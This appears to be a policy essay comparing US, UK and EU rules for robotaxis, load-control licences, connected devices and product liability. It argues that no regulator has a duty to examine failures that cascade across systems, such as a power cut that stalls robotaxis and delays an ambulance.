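Regulators have considerable power over individual companies but little over how those companies' systems fail together. California can order a robotaxi fleet off the freeways, and Britain plans to let Ofgem, its energy regulator, revoke a load controller's licence. But if a power cut stops robotaxis and the stopped cars delay an ambulance, several bodies can each examine one part of the failure, and nobody has a duty to examine in advance how such a chain of events could happen.

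The table shows where the main laws stood in late 2026.

| Law | Status | When its main duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | In force | During operation |
| California's driverless-car rules | Adopted 28 April 2026 | Before release and during operation |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Before release and during operation |
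| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted June 2026; due to take effect in early 2027 | Before release and during operation |
| Britain's load control licence | Planned; compulsory from March 2028 | Before release and during operation |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Before release and during operation |
| EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Before release and during operation |
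| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | After harm |

### Before release

The US federal government doesn't approve new cars before they are sold. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but don't test how an automated driving system drives. California also requires a company to get a permit from the DMV, to which it must now submit a safety case. The company needs separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

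Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will require government approval before a car may drive itself. Ministers must set safety principles based on the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the car drives. If nobody in the car is in charge of it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. For example, if a robotaxi's software makes it wait at a dark junction, the authorised entity must answer for the stop, and the operator must answer if nobody comes to move the car. One company can hold both roles.

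Before ministers permit a robotaxi service, the Act requires them to consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. San Francisco has been asking for a similar say over robotaxi companies' emergency plans.

Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, test results and a way to monitor its cars in service. Countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals, but the United States keeps its own self-certification system. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding a recovery plan for fleet-level failures, which suggests that the adopted text concentrates on the individual vehicle.

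The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected home devices to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable weaknesses and provide security updates, generally for at least five years. It also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the device needs that service to work. Cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law are exempt. The Act is about security, so a hub and a lock can both comply and still lock the front door during a fire because of two badly matched automation rules.

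The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that controls a city's traffic signals could qualify. A robotaxi's driving software falls under vehicle-approval law instead, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

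A load controller's scheduling software is harder to classify. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A program that only schedules electricity use for cheap hours probably doesn't qualify, but one that prevents transformers from overloading might. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including traffic and electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

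### Who will need a load control licence

Britain's planned licence covers both load controllers and flexibility service providers, the firms that deal with the customer. The draft *Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026* (UK government, 2026) need approval from both Houses of Parliament. Once the licensing requirement takes effect, doing either job without a licence or an exemption will be an offence.

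The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has published worked cases showing who needs a licence. A company that changes a power limit in transit to a charger needs one, because it changes what the charger does. A telecoms company that only queues the message doesn't, and neither does a manufacturer whose software update leaves the charger's response unchanged.

In August 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero proposed three exemptions:

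- Companies that control only appliances the scheme doesn't cover.
- Flexibility service providers that serve only larger businesses.
- Companies that control appliances only for the consumer's benefit, not for the grid or electricity traders.

The third exemption depends on a company's purpose rather than its effect on the grid. Suppose a manufacturer's cloud service starts 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each at midnight to save their owners money. Together they draw 700 MW, more than twice the level at which a licensed load controller would face the strictest security duties, but the manufacturer may not need a licence. The random delay required of each charger would make the rise in demand more gradual, but it would not protect against an attacker who broke into the manufacturer's cloud. Britain would have to rely on its product-security rules for that.

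The exemption is narrower for companies that trade electricity. They must hold a licence even if nobody can show that their trading is connected to the appliances they control.

The department also asked whether to exempt small companies from the licence, with possible limits of 1, 5, 10 or 35 MW. It estimates that these correspond to about 130, 750, 1,500 and 5,250 car chargers. It found that the licence could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue, though it calls the evidence limited. It expects an incident at one small load controller to be local and short. But 40 chargers starting together could overload the transformer on the invented street described earlier, so even the lowest limit would exempt companies that control enough chargers to cause an overload. The department considered denying the exemption to companies whose appliances are concentrated in one area, but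 decided this would be too complex for the first phase.

### What the licence will require

Load controllers have three grid-security duties. They must join the industry codes that govern the electricity system, although the code bodies have not yet decided which of their rules will apply to load control. They must consider the foreseeable effects of their instructions on consumers, appliances and the grid, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Finally, they must meet cyber-security standards that depend on their size.

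The planned security rules differ for companies that control 300 MW or more, equivalent to about 43,000 chargers of 7 kW. Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) explains that the government expects to place these larger companies under the same security regime as other essential services, if Parliament passes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The consultation on *Large load controllers Tier 1 Cyber Assessment Framework and associated guidance* gave autumn 2026 as the expected publication date for their standard. Smaller companies will have 18 months from March 2028, until September 2029, to show that they meet a separate standard. Several respondents to Ofgem warned that capacity is a poor measure of risk, because a small company's automation or connections to other systems can also be dangerous.

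Customers will have to give explicit permission before anyone controls their appliances. Flexibility service providers must explain how much control they will have, recommend only suitable services, let customers leave, and charge only proportionate exit fees. Customers will be able to take complaints to the Energy Ombudsman, which settles disputes with energy companies. But the government has postponed a dedicated advice and advocacy service, which some respondents thought vulnerable customers would need from the start.

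Ofgem's *Load control consumer protection guidance* (2026) uses "must" for getting explicit permission but only "should" for offering an override. The draft appliance rules will instead require manufacturers to build an override into new products. A lock like the one Xcel Energy imposed in Colorado might therefore not breach the licence in itself, and customers with older appliances could have no guaranteed override.

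If Ofgem hasn't processed an application within nine months, the company gets its licence automatically. Ofgem therefore wants existing companies to apply within three months of applications opening in March 2027, so that they have an answer by March 2028, when the licence becomes compulsory. This protects customers from losing a service because of a backlog, but a company could get a licence before anyone has finished assessing its security. Ofgem could still revoke the licence on seven days' notice if the application contained a material misstatement.

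### During operation

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days. NHTSA can demand records, investigate defects and order a recall if a company refuses to carry one out. These powers suit a fault such as driving past school buses, but fit less well when the cars work as designed and the company has too few people answering requests, which is how Koopman described the San Francisco stoppage.

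California's DMV can restrict particular operations without suspending a company's whole permit, which makes it easier to act early. It used this power in November 2026 to limit Waymo's freeway operations, and ABC Audio (2026) reports that the order was based on a finding of "imminent hazard to public safety". Since July 2026, police have also been able to give a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice is not a fine, but the company must forward it to the DMV, which can then see whether the same violation keeps happening.

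The rules also require companies to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo kept dispatchers waiting far longer.

Federal law may eventually impose duties too. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed standards in July to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and backing up intersections. Unless Congress passes them, cities outside California depend on their own states' rules.

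Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will let ministers demand information, order a company to correct a problem, fine it, or suspend a car's authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find out what went wrong rather than assign blame, which may make it easier for companies to speak openly.

For load controllers, Ofgem plans to spend the first year or two mainly helping companies comply, but will take enforcement action if the risk to consumers or the market is serious. It can seek an independent audit or payments to the people affected. Revoking a licence is slow because Ofgem must usually give a company that ignores a formal order three months to put things right, and then at least 30 days' notice. That is reasonable when a company treats its customers badly, but too slow for a dangerous fault.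 For that, Ofgem would have to rely on a provisional order, which it can make quickly.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already has a much shorter deadline. Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product, or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a fuller report within 72 hours.

### After harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for defective products without proving that anyone was careless. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes four changes that matter for automated systems:

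- Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a device or from the cloud.
- A manufacturer remains liable after the sale for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to provide security updates.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its link to the harm, provided that the claimant shows it is likely.

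Claims cover death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim, so a city can't use the directive to recover the cost of clearing stalled cars.

The directive may also cover remote assistance. It applies to digital services without which a product cannot perform one of its functions, and a robotaxi that can't cross a dark junction until a remote assistant responds seems to depend on such a service. But a person provides this help, and courts have yet to decide whether that makes a difference.

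The directive does not bind Britain, where the product liability law dates from 1987 and leaves it unclear whether software alone is a product. A separate law from 2018 makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay crash victims first, so they do not have to prove a software error. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### One power cut and one late ambulance

In a hypothetical case, a power cut knocks out a district's traffic signals, and a robotaxi stops in a narrow street to request help, blocking an ambulance. The ambulance reaches its patient 20 minutes late, and the patient dies. The real delay in San Francisco in December 2025 was twice as long.

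| Question | California | Britain, once its new laws apply |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand the robotaxi company's records? | DMV, Public Utilities Commission, NHTSA | Ministers, incident inspectors |
| Who can order changes to the cars or the service? | The same three, each within its own powers | Ministers |
| Who can investigate the electricity company? | Public Utilities Commission | Ofgem |
| Who can award damages? | Civil courts | Civil courts |

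California's Public Utilities Commission comes closest to having authority over the whole failure, because it regulates both robotaxi passenger services and private electricity companies such as PG&E. It could require PG&E to warn robotaxi companies about power cuts, and require those companies to withdraw their cars when warned. In Britain, Ofgem could investigate the network company and any load controller whose appliances had overloaded the supply, but it would have no authority over the robotaxi.

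The family would find it hard to win damages. Courts in both places normally ask whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the death. Suppose that 30 of every 100 similar patients die even if the ambulance is on time, and 45 die if it is 20 minutes late. The delay then causes 15 of the 45 deaths, so the chance that it caused any given one is a third. If the families had only these statistics, all 45 could lose, even though the delay had killed 15 people. In general, if p₀ is the risk of death without the delay and p₁ the risk with it, the chance that the delay caused a given death is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. This exceeds one half only if the delay more than doubles the risk.

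The family must also show that the robotaxi company was at fault or that the car was defective. The company could reply that the car stopped as intended and that the electricity company caused the emergency. Britain's insurance law might not help the family either, because it covers accidents, and it is unclear whether a stationary car that delays an ambulance has caused one.

In an EU country, the new directive would make some of this easier. The family could obtain the car's logs, and the company, if liable, would have to pay them in full even if the electricity company had contributed. It could then try to recover a share from the electricity company. But the family would still need to show that the delay was a likely cause of death, and a one-in-three chance may not be enough.

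Damages are therefore a weak incentive to prevent this kind of harm. Regulators can do more, because they can order a change without proving that a particular delay killed a particular patient.

### Duties that nobody holds

Even if every company obeyed every law described here, four jobs could remain undone:

- Before a power cut, nobody has to work out how robotaxis, heat pumps and mobile phone masts will affect each other.
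- During it, the network company doesn't have to inform robotaxi companies when the supply is stable enough for their cars to return.
- Afterwards, nobody has to combine all the companies' records into one account of what happened.
- In a home, nobody has to check rules that run on different companies' devices against each other.

The same gap appeared in the load control consultation. According to Ofgem, several respondents pointed out that cyber risks can arise from interactions between systems as well as inside one company. They warned that requirements aimed only at organisations might miss the risks from interactions. Ofgem kept its proposed security requirements, which apply to companies individually.

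Britain could fill part of the gap by extending the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which requires electricity distributors, telephone companies, railways and others to cooperate with emergency services and share information for emergency planning. The Act doesn't list robotaxi companies or load controllers. Adding the larger ones would bring them into the same planning groups as the companies whose failures affect them. It wouldn't solve the problem inside the home, where the household itself usually combines the systems.

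### The case against overlapping approvals

Companies have good reasons to resist another layer of approval. In its response to the government, Energy UK (2026), the energy industry's trade association, welcomed customer protection but said that the uncertain scope, the timetable and the overlap with existing rules threatened the licence's viability. In its response to Ofgem, it asked why electricity suppliers should provide evidence similar to what they had already given for their supply licences. Suppliers also feared that they could be penalised twice for the same mistake under two sets of rules.

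Overlap can also harm customers. Some respondents told the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero that manufacturers might remove smart features to avoid needing a licence. Small companies could leave the market, leaving customers with less choice. The regulator, Ofgem, will also recover its costs through network charges, which households pay in their bills even if they never use load control.

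The government and Ofgem accepted much of this argument. Suppliers with household customers won't have to provide evidence about their finances and management again, and Ofgem expects to exempt licensed suppliers from consumer conditions that their supply licences already cover. The security duties will still apply to any supplier that acts as a load controller. This division is sensible because a company with a supply licence has shown that it can bill its customers fairly, but not that it can safely switch 50,000 heat pumps.

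A joint approval for everything in a city would be much harder to justify. Robotaxi companies release new software often, and if each release needed the consent of the electricity and telephone regulators, urgent fixes could take months. But the objection to duplication doesn't apply to the four missing duties, because nobody performs them now. Companies could start by giving emergency planners the list suggested earlier of their assumptions about power, communications and roads, which they would have to update only when those assumptions changed.
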